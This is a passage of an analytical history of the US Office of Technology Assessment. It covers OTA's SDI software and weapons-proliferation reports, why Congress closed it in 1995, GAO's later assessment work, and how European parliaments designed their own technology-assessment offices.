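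Supporters and critics of SDI agreed that any computer program of this size would contain errors. Testing finds some errors but not all. The computer scientist John Shore had calculated that checking every addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. The usual engineering measures of reliability do not help much either, because they assume that parts fail at random and that replacing a part fixes the fault. But software fails whenever it receives inputs that expose an error, and a fresh copy will fail in the same way.

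OTA examined why people still rely on many large programs. It listed features that dependable systems tend to have, and compared SDI with the American long-distance telephone network, which SDI's supporters often cited, and with SAFEGUARD, an earlier missile defence that was never used in battle.

| Feature | SDI | SAFEGUARD | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rough use | No | No | Yes |
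| A predictable environment | No | No | Yes |
| Failures that cost little | No | No | Yes |
| Stable requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-understood predecessors | No | Yes | Yes |

Engineers from AT&T's Bell Laboratories had written to Congress that new telephone equipment rarely worked reliably when first connected to the network, despite rigorous testing. They expected about one error in every thousand lines of new software. But when an exchange failed, they could reroute the calls and repair it. NASA had built the space shuttle with four identical flight computers and a fifth running different software as a backup. On an early launch attempt, the backup itself caused a failure when it could not synchronise with the others, and NASA had to postpone the flight 20 minutes before lift-off.

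SDI would first be used under realistic conditions in a nuclear war, and probably only once, so its builders would have to rely on simulated battles. Engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens. OTA could not see how anyone would do this for many nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or for Soviet countermeasures that had not yet been observed. Each new countermeasure would also require a software revision, and revisions introduce errors, so the Soviet Union would partly control how often the software had to change.

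On these grounds OTA judged that the system would have a "significant probability" of "catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of 90% or more of expected performance, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. A system built to destroy 10,000 warheads would meet the definition if it stopped only 1,000. OTA explained "significant" as "large enough to take seriously" and gave no number.

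OTA had a good reason not to give a number, since it argued at length that nobody could measure the dependability of such software. But without a number, a member of Congress could read the phrase as 10% or as 70%. The evidence strongly supports the claim that the United States could not know beforehand whether the system would work. Its support for the claim that the system would probably fail is much weaker, because one cannot calculate a failure rate from a list of missing safeguards.

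### The replies to the software finding

SDIO officials told OTA that the software problems were manageable and that they could test the system adequately. They pointed out that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence without testing either as a complete system. Frederick Brooks, a prominent computer scientist, supported them, telling a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not build such software with existing methods. OTA printed his statement and also quoted his warnings elsewhere that engineers should expect to throw away their first attempt at any large new system.

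OTA accepted part of the Minuteman comparison. Both superpowers already relied for deterrence on missile forces that nobody had ever used in war. A defence might deter the Soviet Union simply because Soviet planners could not be sure it would fail. But OTA thought the United States would not want to base a major change of nuclear strategy on a system it had little confidence in. The importance of the software risk therefore depended on the purpose of the defence. OTA thought the risk might seem acceptable in the first phase, which would hardly alter the strategic balance.

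The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) accused the critics of assuming one huge program on a central computer. It argued that designers could divide the work among many small computers, so that the failure of one would not bring down the rest. The Eastport Study Group, which advised SDIO, had estimated in 1985 that a defence with no coordination at all would need only about 20% more weapons. The Heritage paper also cited a newer proposal, Brilliant Pebbles, in which thousands of small satellites would find and strike missiles largely on their own.

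Decentralisation would make each program simpler, but the charge was unfair to OTA, which had discussed the Eastport proposal and noted that the analysis behind the 20% figure was not available. OTA's point about copies also applies here. If thousands of satellites run the same software, one error could disable them all at once, so dividing the work protects only against faults that the parts do not share.

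The Heritage paper proposed testing with realistic simulated attacks, since a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. That is true, but it does not address OTA's doubt about whether the people writing the simulation would know what a real attack looked like.

The Heritage paper was right about the press. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported OTA's "significant probability" of catastrophic failure as meaning that the system "likely" would fail that way. The Heritage paper defended OTA's phrase as a professional statistician's usage. That is an odd defence, because OTA had explained the phrase in everyday words. A rough numerical range might have prevented the misreading, but OTA would then have had to defend figures it thought nobody could calculate.

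### What the 1988 report left out

According to OTA, technical experts broadly agreed that significant parts of SDI's research were in the national interest, but disagreed about whether this research belonged in a programme that aimed at a decision on deployment in the early 1990s. OTA said that question was outside its mandate and did not address it.

This was a narrow reading. The law asked for the "implications" of the programme as well as its feasibility, and OTA's list of options for Congress included a return to the more modest research that preceded SDI, which was not aimed at any particular deployment. Members could see the alternative, but OTA did not tell them how much of the valuable research would survive the change or what it would cost. It did publish some relevant figures. By mid-1987 SDIO had committed $275.9 million to battle management, including about $78 million for simulations.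 Less than $6 million was for fault tolerance and new methods of software engineering, both of which OTA considered especially difficult.

The Defense Department also limited what OTA could publish. OTA delivered a classified version to Congress at the end of August 1987, but the public version took until May 1988. SDIO's staff helped OTA revise the text until both offices agreed that it contained no secrets. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, on how the Soviet Union might evade or attack the defence. OTA printed their tables of contents, put their main conclusions in the summary and protested that the decision "stifles rational public debate".

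The missing chapters contained the analysis behind some of OTA's most serious findings. One was that the Soviets could severely weaken the first phase by firing nuclear-armed rockets from the ground at the satellites. SDIO answered that protective measures could meet this threat. The public could follow and judge the argument about software, but on whether the satellites would survive, it had only the two offices' conflicting conclusions.

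### Germ weapons and the 1993 report

After the Cold War, Congress worried more about smaller states that might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. OTA wrote *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) for two Senate committees, with the endorsement of three other congressional committees. The report covered what these weapons can do, what would follow if more states had them, and which policies might slow their spread. A later report was to analyse specific policy options.

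The comparison between the three kinds of weapon shaped the findings.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough cost of a programme | $200 million for one bomb a year, made openly; 10 to 50 times as much for a larger secret effort | Under $10 million for a large arsenal | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Main technical difficulty | Obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium | Keeping the germs potent until they reach people | Some steps in making nerve agents |
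| Use in war | Twice, in 1945 | Limited; Japan used plague in China in the Second World War | Heavy in the First World War; some 50,000 Iranian casualties in the 1980s |

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differ more than the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" suggests. OTA doubted whether chemical weapons belonged in the category, since they kill far fewer people for their weight. Extrapolating from animal tests, it estimated that ten grams of anthrax spores could cause as many casualties as a ton of nerve agent if an attacker spread the spores well and people inhaled them. In favourable conditions, a biological weapon could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon of comparable size.

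OTA also explained why such estimates are unreliable. People differ greatly in their sensitivity to germs, the wind determines where the cloud goes, and the germs must stay alive long enough to infect someone. These uncertainties help to explain the 23-fold range in its best-known projection, quoted in Wilson's *Biological Terrorism*, that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Even the lower figure would be a catastrophe, so the projection is precise enough to show that the weapon should be taken seriously, but it is of little use for deciding how much vaccine or how many hospital beds a city needs.

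Wilson presents the projection as an early warning about terrorism. OTA's summary mentioned terrorists but focused mainly on states. A footnote in the companion volume, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, says that the study does not address terrorist use of biological agents and refers readers to an earlier OTA report. The Washington figure describes the result of a successful release. The likelihood of a terrorist attack depends mostly on whether a small group could produce the spores and spread them effectively, which the figure does not measure.

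OTA only ranked how likely different weapons were to be used. Judging by past use, it considered chemical weapons much more likely to appear in a future war than nuclear or biological ones. Past use is reasonable evidence when conditions stay the same, but the report was about a change in conditions. OTA wrote that the spread of the biotechnology and drug industries had made nearly all the equipment for biological weapons widely available.

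### What OTA could say about unprecedented events

OTA did best when it could break an unprecedented event into parts for which there was past evidence. Scientists already knew a great deal about blast and fallout, which helped OTA assess a large nuclear war. For the use of a space-based defence in battle, it could draw on engineers' decades of experience with large computer programs that failed on first use. Where there was no such evidence, as with the recovery of a bombed economy, OTA described the possibilities without ranking them.

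OTA was much weaker on probability. Its casualty figures all assume an attack, and its judgement about software assumes a war. Congress had asked what would happen, or whether something would work, not how likely the disaster was. Members who wanted to weigh nuclear war or a germ attack against other dangers had to estimate its likelihood without OTA's help.

The gaps in these reports had different causes. The 1979 study ignored military power because the Senate committee was interested in civilians. OTA itself chose not to judge the dispute over civil defence and to read its SDI mandate narrowly, and it said so in print each time. The Pentagon removed the three chapters, and OTA told readers about the removal.

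## 1995: Why Congress closed OTA, and what replaced it

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years. Their campaign platform, the Contract with America, promised to reduce the number of House committees and cut committee staff by a third. Graves and Schuman (2020) write in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, also wanted to eliminate an entire agency, to give Republicans the moral authority for deeper cuts in the executive branch. OTA had a budget of $21.3 million, less than one percent of what Congress spent on itself, and at most 143 permanent staff, or about 200 people including contractors.

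### How the votes went

The funding bill that the House took up in June 1995 contained no money for OTA. Vic Fazio, a Democrat, offered an amendment to save it. Amo Houghton, a Republican who had run the glass company Corning, proposed cutting the budget to $15 million and moving the office into the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that the House preferred Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, and then voted against the amendment as a whole. The next day's Congressional Record (1995) shows members still protesting about the handling of that vote. The House voted again and adopted the plan by 220 to 204. (The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the plan had failed, which is true only of the first attempt.)

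The Senate's appropriations committee opposed the move, arguing that a merger would harm the Congressional Research Service. On 20 July Senator Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, tried to save OTA on the Senate floor and lost by 54 to 45 (AIP, *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee*, 1995; COSSA, *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office*, 1995). Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close it. Their agreement, published on govinfo, set aside $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown, withdrew the $15 million that the House had given the Congressional Research Service, and restored the Library of Congress's funding. The Librarian of Congress, James Billington, had lobbied hard against the transfer, which threatened to take money from his budget.

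Houghton's farewell speech, *In Memoriam* (1995), gave OTA's closing date as 29 September. President Clinton vetoed the funding bill four days later for reasons unrelated to OTA, and signed an identical one on 19 November. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so a later Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing its board. The House had already stopped appointing board members in 1995, and the senators carried on without their House colleagues.

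### Cost, duplication, slowness and bias

Closing OTA saved too little money to matter for its own sake. Houghton's compromise would already have cut the budget by about a third and removed 50 of 190 jobs. The best evidence that Republicans valued the cut as a symbol is David Mason's testimony to a House committee in April 1995, before the votes. Mason, of the Heritage Foundation, said OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but he still wanted Congress to abolish it so that Republicans could demand sacrifices elsewhere. Some Democrats also voted to close it. Senator Harry Reid called it "a luxury" that Congress could no longer afford.

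Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on the OTA board, replied that the office saved more than it cost. He credited it with saving $368 million on a Social Security computer purchase, and said its warnings had helped save $60 billion on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal programme to replace imported oil. The $60 billion would have funded OTA for well over two thousand years, but OTA was only one of the influences on the synthetic fuels decision.

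The leadership wanted to close an agency for symbolic reasons, and it chose OTA partly because OTA was small. In the same round of cuts, Congress reduced staff at the larger agencies that advised it, but closed only OTA.

| Body | Staff in 1994 | Staff in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,947 | 1,306 |
| Senate committees | 1,094 | 929 |
| General Accounting Office | 4,572 | 3,677 |
| Congressional Research Service | 835 | 729 |
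| OTA (limit on permanent staff) | 143 | 0 |

Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, gave duplication as his main reason for closing OTA. He agreed that it had done a good job but said that the Congressional Research Service and the auditors at the General Accounting Office had science staff who could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that auditors did not do this kind of analysis, and that Congress was about to cut the agencies that were supposed to take it over. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, points out that members had also raised the concern about duplication when they first discussed creating OTA.

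Later events support Inouye. Congress took back the money that would have paid the Congressional Research Service for the work, and the General Accounting Office did not start doing technology assessments until 2002, after Congress told it to. Congress used the National Academies more for a while, then returned to its earlier level of use. Jon Peha, an engineering professor whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, explained in 2006 that the Academies were a poor substitute because they usually look for a consensus on what Congress should do, whereas many members want policy options. Other bodies covered the same subjects, as Packard said, but they did not answer the same kind of question.

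Critics and supporters agreed that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often came out well after Congress had decided. OTA's staff tried to make up for this with briefings, testimony and working papers. Its slowness probably made OTA easier to close, but the office had been just as slow in the 1980s, when Congress kept funding it.

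OTA had also long been accused of bias. The Pentagon tried to have its first paper on missile defence withdrawn in 1984, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". *Science and Congress*, published in The New Atlantis in 2004, called Republican belief in OTA's bias the main reason the party opposed bringing it back. Yet several prominent Republicans defended OTA in 1995, including Grassley, Houghton, Senator Ted Stevens and Curt Weldon, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research. The Heritage Foundation, which had published the most detailed attack on OTA's missile defence work, now praised the office. Graves and Schuman, who both want Congress to have such an office again, treat resentment over missile defence as a real motive but a much weaker one than the wish for a symbolic cut. Members may have resented OTA without saying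 so on the floor.

Richard Sclove, who campaigns for public participation in technology policy, made a different criticism in 2010. He thought OTA had helped create the impression that policy analysis can be objective, and so had hidden the value judgements in framing a study. An even split between the parties would not prevent this, because Republicans and Democrats can share an assumption. The point does not appear in any of the speeches from the 1995 debate that the Congressional Research Service reprints. Members argued about whether OTA favoured one side but said little about how it chose its questions.

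### Whether too few members wanted OTA

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argued in October 2026 that OTA closed for lack of demand, because too few members of Congress had ever used it. She draws on work by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that scientific advice influences decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient when it bears on a pending decision and arrives in time to inform it, credible when it is technically sound, and legitimate when the people affected regard the process that produced it as fair. In 2003 Cash and his colleagues added that most attempts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others.

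According to Goldman, OTA gained credibility and legitimacy but never salience. Gaining legitimacy may have limited its salience. When the board stepped back from day-to-day decisions under Gibbons, the office looked fairer, but fewer members took part in its work.

Graves and Schuman report that OTA received many more requests than it could accept. Between 1990 and 1995, two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, requested 55 reports, while the Small Business committee requested one. Some members clearly found OTA useful, but they were few and sat on a few committees. The 1972 Act had produced this pattern by giving ordinary members no right to make requests. A former OTA official interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* said that one of OTA's main weaknesses was its lack of a following among ordinary members. In 1995 the new leadership was also cutting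 the staff and independence of the committees, which were OTA's main users.

It is also easy to claim that an adviser lacked salience once it has lost its funding, so the theory needs a measure of salience that does not depend on whether the adviser kept its funding. Requests for its work are one such measure, and by that measure OTA was salient to a minority of Congress.

Will Rinehart, in Cato Unbound, instead thinks OTA might have survived with one party's support if it had been less neutral. This runs against Bruce Bimber's theory that an office serving many masters protects itself by taking no side. The fate of the Democratic Study Group counts against Rinehart. This caucus of liberal House Democrats produced well-regarded research and had the partisan following that OTA lacked, but Gingrich ended its public funding in the same year. OTA's obvious ally in 1994 would also have been the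 Democrats, who had just lost control of Congress.

OTA also had defenders in Congress. Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* describes the director, Roger Herdman, as surprised when the House voted to keep a smaller version of the agency. A majority of the House and 45 senators voted to preserve its functions. But the party leaders were not among them, and the negotiators who wrote the final bill could ignore OTA's supporters with little risk. The leadership appears to have closed OTA because it wanted a symbol and closing this agency would inconvenience the fewest members. The complaints about duplication, delay and bias made the decision easier to defend.

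### What committees did without OTA

One might expect committees that had relied on OTA to call more outside experts after it closed. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (American Political Science Review, 2023), Ban, Park and You tested whether they did. They compiled a record of 74,082 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and sorted the 755,540 witnesses by employer into 18 types. About 8% were research witnesses, a category that combined universities and think tanks.

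They then compared the House committees that had requested the most OTA reports, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, with the other House committees. Both groups went through the 1994 election and the arrival of a Republican majority under a Democratic president. If those events affected all committees alike, the gap between the groups would not change, so a change after 1995 would point to something that affected the OTA users in particular. They tracked the gap over three two-year Congresses before the 1995 cuts and three from then on. The groups showed no diverging trend before 1995.

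Before the cuts, 7.3% of witnesses came from universities and think tanks. Afterwards, the share in the two committees fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees, equivalent to a drop from 7.3% to about 5.5%. The total number of witnesses in the two committees also fell at first but soon recovered, while the shortage of research witnesses lasted through 2000, the end of the period studied.

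Ban and colleagues suggest that it takes knowledge to find a good expert. OTA's staff had helped committees navigate the research and choose between competing specialists, and the committees had also lost many of their own staff. If this is right, in-house advisers help a legislature use outside knowledge rather than simply replacing it.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of losing OTA from the effect of the staff cuts. The cuts hit every committee, but a committee that handles technical subjects may suffer more from losing the same share of its staff. The affected group has only two committees, so something else particular to them in 1995, such as the preferences of their new chairmen, could have caused the drop. The figures also cover only who spoke at hearings, not what members learned from OTA's reports before 1995 or whether laws became worse afterward. And because an academic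 physicist and an analyst at a party-aligned think tank both count as research witnesses, the figures would not show a change in the proportion of each.

### Technology assessment moves to the auditors

Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, tried for years to revive OTA's work. In 2004 the House rejected one of his amendments by 252 to 115 (AIP, 2004). According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have funded a $30 million centre at the General Accounting Office, which was renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that year.

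By then GAO was already doing some of OTA's work on a much smaller scale. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for a trial. Three senators chose border-control technologies as the subject, and GAO narrowed it to biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition, after consulting congressional staff. GAO followed its usual audit procedures but added two meetings with 35 outside experts, who also advised on privacy and civil liberties. It published the assessment in November 2002.

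The senators had settled on a purpose before the trial began, and GAO's task was to examine the tools for it. That was a legitimate task, but it left less room for comparing different ways to reach a goal, as OTA had done. GAO also had less control over its subjects. Before 1995, OTA's evenly divided board chose what OTA would study, whereas in 2004 the Senate's appropriations committee wanted GAO to take on only subjects of national importance backed by the leaders of both houses.

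The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 2020, Congress had never given GAO a legal mandate for technology assessment. Instead, Congress sent instructions in the reports that accompany each year's funding bill, and in some years it sent none. From 2002 to April 2020, GAO published 16 assessments, about as many as OTA had once completed in a single year.

Congress asked for more in 2018, and in January 2019 GAO set up a unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to expand it from 49 staff to 70 within the year and later to as many as 140, about the size of OTA. But assessment is only part of the unit's work, which also includes auditing federal science programmes, writing guides on estimating costs and schedules, and running a laboratory for new auditing methods.

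Auditors usually ask whether a programme works as intended and spends its money properly. Some people the National Academy of Public Administration interviewed in 2019 doubted that this "audit culture" suited work on technologies that do not yet have a programme to audit. Graves and Schuman proposed splitting the work, with GAO concentrating on federal programmes and spending and a small new office looking ahead at emerging technologies.

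### The 2019 study and the option it did not examine

The National Academy of Public Administration is an independent body that advises governments on management. In 2018 Congress told the Congressional Research Service to hire it, or a similar body, to study whether Congress needed a separate office for science advice and whether such an office would duplicate existing ones. The study team interviewed 127 people. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that only 24 were current congressional staff and only one, Representative Bill Foster, was a sitting member. Some staff replied that they were too busy to talk.

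Their absence fits the panel's conclusions about Congress. Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63% between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses. Members' offices were putting more of their effort into answering constituents. The panel thought Congress's lack of capacity to absorb advice was a bigger problem than any lack of advice. Holt made a similar point to a House committee in 2006, saying that members had plenty of information but little ability to judge its worth (AIP 2006).

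The panel recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. The adviser would help committees recruit scientific staff and would commission studies of emerging technologies. The panel did not recommend restoring OTA. Members later explained that they had not evaluated that option because Congress seemed to have chosen GAO for technology assessment. One of them, Michael McCord, told a House committee that restoring OTA was not a terrible idea, but that one could not overlook 25 years of Congress deciding against it.

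Congress had asked whether it needed a separate office, and the panel treated Congress's past refusals as evidence about what was feasible. That kind of assumption settles a study before the research is done. Thomas reports that Yuri Beckelman, an aide to a congressman who wanted OTA back, objected that it was not the panel's job to decide what Congress could defend, and that an office with a bipartisan board would be easier to defend than a lone adviser. The panel had a fair reason for caution, since an office that closes after two years is of little use. But its study did not show how a restored OTA would compare with a larger GAO unit.

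In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA. Senate appropriators gave it nothing, saying they were waiting for the study meant to inform that decision, and the final law contained no money for OTA.

### Whose frames filled the gap

The cuts of 1995 gave party leaders more control over how Congress understood an issue. Between 1994 and 2016, House leadership staff grew from 112 to 239, while the Science Committee's staff fell from 92 to 51. Graves and Schuman argue that members also came to depend more on think tanks and trade associations, and that the leadership probably intended this. The evidence for this greater dependence is weaker than the evidence for the growth in leadership staff. The hearings data partly contradict it, because the committees that had used OTA most called fewer witnesses from universities and think tanks combined. But lobbyists and think tanks do much of their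 work outside hearings, and no comparable record of that work exists.

Kate Kohn writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) that lobbyists for large AI companies have been offering draft bills to congressional offices that lack the expertise to evaluate them. One draft would let the government block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Kohn's organisation wants OTA restored, so she has a reason to choose a striking case. Still, the draft settles several questions that an assessment ought to leave open. The government would have to show that a danger was imminent, so it could not act on a serious danger that was slow or uncertain. An assessor working for Congress would have compared this threshold with lower ones, and with a rule requiring the company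 to show that its model was safe.

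## 1983 to 2012: European parliaments build their own offices, and some lose them

Members of several European parliaments knew OTA and wanted something like it. A German delegation visited the office in 1974, and the founders of the Danish office also drew on it. France set up its office in 1983, followed by Denmark in 1985, the Netherlands in 1986, the European Parliament in 1987, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990. That year the six offices formed the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), on the initiative of Lord Kennet, who chaired the British office's advisory board (Peissl and Barland, *Cross-European Technology Assessment*). Its members hold a yearly conference, and any three of them can start a joint project. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has its own parliament and founded an office in 2000.

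The Europeans changed OTA's design considerably. OTA was ten to fifteen times the size of a typical European office, according to *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014). In most European countries the government also depends on a majority in parliament, so that majority often has the least interest in checking ministers. The founders of each office had to decide how much control to give the majority, and they reached different answers.

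### France: members write the reports

In the early 1980s French members of parliament debated the government's nuclear, space and cable programmes and concluded that they could not evaluate them. They created an office of deputies and senators, known as OPECST. When the governing body or a committee of either house refers a subject to the office, it appoints one or more of its members as rapporteurs. The rapporteurs hold hearings, travel, and write a report with help from parliamentary civil servants and sometimes a group of outside experts. The report usually ends with recommendations.

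The founders had considered letting scientists do the analysis and members draw the conclusions. According to people who were there, members soon rejected the idea because turning scientific results into policy conclusions is itself political and requires detailed knowledge of the subject.

Readers of a French report therefore know that an elected politician is responsible for its judgements. But the design favours questions parliament is already considering, such as the direction of national programmes, and it brings members close to the big research institutions. In EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the French office lists the academies, the atomic energy commission and the national research centre among the bodies it works with. Citizens without allies in parliament or in those institutions have few ways to get their questions studied.

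### Germany: a research institute works under contract

Members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, argued about an office for about 16 years. Employers feared a bureaucracy that would hold back innovation, while the Greens feared that an office would help sell new technology to the public. The Greens wanted an academy for public debate, and the Social Democrats wanted a parliamentary commission with its own scientists. Both plans needed 40 to 50 researchers. In 1989 the majority chose the Christian Democrats' plan for a small unit.

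The Bundestag puts the running of its office out to tender every five years. The Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre won the first contract in August 1990, and its successor, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, still runs the office. A nuclear research centre would have had an obvious interest in some of the office's subjects. To prevent the institute from using the office to lobby, the contract bars it from instructing the head of the office, as the current head explains (Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*).

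### Denmark and the Netherlands: offices that also address the public

Opposition parties created the Danish Board of Technology while they held a combined majority against a Conservative-led minority government. They had recently kept nuclear power out of Denmark and wanted the public to debate other technologies too. Anyone could suggest a topic, and the Board chose four to seven of the 50 to 200 suggestions it received each year. After 1995 the research minister appointed its chairman and three other governors, and bodies such as trade unions, employers and local authorities nominated the rest.

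The Board's director, Lars Klüver, described a policy that differed from OTA's neutrality. When others were pushing a technology hard, as with nanotechnology, the Board usually argued for caution. In energy, where nobody knew which technologies to choose, it also took responsibility for promoting innovation. This policy could correct a one-sided debate, but the Board first had to judge which way the debate leaned.

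The energy sector requested the Board's energy study of 2004 to 2007. Ten researchers, officials and representatives of companies and campaign groups steered it, and a panel of about 20 members of parliament from all parties ran four public hearings. The project set targets of halving oil use from its 2003 level and carbon dioxide emissions from their 1990 level by 2025. Members asked for a single concrete scenario, and all parties supported the result, which contributed to negotiations on a national energy strategy in 2007. The study examined how to reach the targets but did not assess whether other targets would have been better.

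The government funds the Dutch office, now called the Rathenau Institute, through the Royal Academy of Arts and Sciences. No sitting member of parliament serves on its board. The institute sets its own programme after consulting outsiders, and its researchers publish books and work with broadcasters as well as advising parliament. Its project on the trade in human body material produced a television documentary, *Baby for Sale*. A parliamentary round table followed, and the cabinet took a formal position. An institute like this can raise a moral question before any committee has asked about it, but must then persuade members that they need the answer.

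| | France | Germany | Denmark (before 2012) | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks topics | Parliament's governing bodies and committees | Committees and parties propose; all parties must agree | The Board, from public suggestions | The institute, after consultation |
| Who writes | Members of parliament | The office's staff, using commissioned studies | Expert groups or lay panels, with the Board's staff | The institute's researchers |
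| Does it recommend? | Yes | Seldom; it sets out policy options | Usually | Often |
| Frames the design favours | National programmes and choices already before parliament | Questions that no party objects to | Effects on daily life, and what affected people want | Ethical and social questions that may not yet be on parliament's agenda |

### Measuring who has influence over an office

Earlier scholars had mostly sorted the offices by their distance from parliament. Ganzevles and his co-authors thought this hid too much, because an institute classed as "independent" of parliament might still depend on government money. They listed nine ways that parliament, government, science and society could influence an office, including paying for it, sitting on its board, shaping its programme, working on its staff and reviewing its drafts. Each office divided 100 points among the four groups for each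 of the nine ways, and the researchers averaged the results with equal weights.

They found five of 15 possible patterns in use. In France, influence lies mainly with parliament. In Germany, parliament and science share it, as they did at OTA. The Dutch office involves parliament, science, society and government, and the Danish Board probably did so before 2012. The Flemish office involved parliament, science and society, while the Austrian one mainly involved science and government.

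The method shows clearly that every office depends on somebody. It is less useful for identifying who holds framing power, because it gives choosing topics no more weight than reviewing a draft. A parliament with complete control over the programme and no other influence would score only 11%. The offices also scored themselves, although colleagues checked the results. The categories are not very stable either. The same project grouped the European Parliament's office with the German one in 2012 (Ganzevles and van Est (2012), in *TA Practices in Europe*) and with the French one two years later.

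### How the German office separates science from politics

Grunwald describes two mandates. Politicians decide what the office should study, judge the results and decide how to act on them. Scientists do the study independently and set out policy options, usually without recommending one.

About every 18 months, committees and party groups in the Bundestag send the office requests, recently 40 to 50 for about 12 projects. The office's staff check whether each request is feasible and propose a list of projects, often combining several requests into one. The research committee's rapporteurs for technology assessment, one from each party, must all agree on the list before the committee decides.

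Grunwald says the consensus rule stops the majority from suppressing the minority's topics. This can work when the parties bargain over a whole list, because a small party can refuse to agree until the list includes something it wants. But the rule also lets any party block a single topic. In the German chapter of *TA Practices in Europe*, Leonhard Hennen and his co-authors acknowledge that consensus may keep really contentious subjects off the list. Hennen and one co-author worked at the institute that runs the office.

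When a study is finished, the research committee approves the report. Approval means only that the office has done what the committee commissioned, and the political debate comes afterwards.

### One German study, from request to committee

The chapter relies mainly on an interview with the project's manager to describe a study of a long, widespread power cut. Four members of the internal affairs committee, each from a different party, had worked with experts on civil protection and noticed that nobody had examined such an event. Their committee unanimously asked for a study, and the research committee approved it in June 2008.

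The office began with a preliminary study to find out which parts of society a power cut would affect most and what data existed. After consulting the members' spokesman, its staff chose to cover telecommunications, transport, water, food, health care, finance and prisons. They left out the causes of a power cut, so the study, like OTA's work on nuclear war, described the consequences of a disaster but not its likelihood.

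They also left out nuclear power stations. The staff expected the dispute over closing them to overshadow everything else, and they did not expect to get reliable data on the stations' emergency plans.

Private companies owned about 80% of the infrastructure in the study, and some refused to share their emergency plans, citing company secrecy. For telecommunications, the office got some of the information from the federal agency for information security instead. The office also depended on the emergency authorities, which gave it a reason to criticise them gently, and its staff took care to reassure them that the study was not a hidden evaluation of their performance.

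The office finished the report in December 2010. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The disaster made the effect of a power cut on a nuclear plant the most urgent question about power cuts. The German study had excluded that question because it was too contentious.

Newspapers obtained the report before the committee approved it. Some used it to argue against closing Germany's nuclear plants quickly, and others to argue for local networks running on renewable energy. One rapporteur then wanted the report to emphasize renewable energy more and to draw conclusions for a pending energy law, but another strongly objected. After an extra meeting, the staff suggested slight changes to some "critical sentences", and every party accepted the report.

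According to the chapter, the changes did not substantially alter the content. But politicians had negotiated over the wording before political judgement was supposed to begin. The chapter does not reproduce the sentences, so readers cannot check how much the changes mattered.

The committee approved the report in April 2011, and on 25 May the two committees discussed it in a televised public meeting with experts and emergency services. The report had found that responsibility for disasters was spread across federal, state and local authorities and thousands of companies, including 5,200 water suppliers. No one had worked out how to inform the public if telephones and broadcasting failed. The interior ministry sent the report to many public authorities. Grunwald credits the report with improvements in civil protection, while the 2012 chapter, written soon after the meeting, says only that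 it raised awareness.

### A Danish consensus conference

Participatory assessment involves lay citizens or interest groups in judging a technology. The Danish Board's best-known participatory method was the consensus conference. The US National Institutes of Health had used conferences of that name to get medical specialists to agree on treatments, and the Danish version gave the specialists' role to ordinary citizens.

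The Board chose the subject and appointed a planning group of people with different views on it, who checked the background material for balance. It then invited members of the public to apply and selected about 14 applicants who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and home region. None could be a specialist in the subject or represent an interest group.

The panel met for two weekends with a facilitator. Its members read the background material, discussed what worried or interested them, and agreed on the main questions for the conference. They also had a say in which experts the Board invited. The panel therefore did most of the framing, but the Board controlled the choice of subject and the background material that introduced it.

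The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The experts answered the panel's questions, and the panel then cross-examined them. Afterwards the citizens withdrew to write a statement. They looked for consensus but could record any remaining disagreements. The next morning they read the statement aloud, and the experts could correct factual errors but not change the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the statement to members of parliament.

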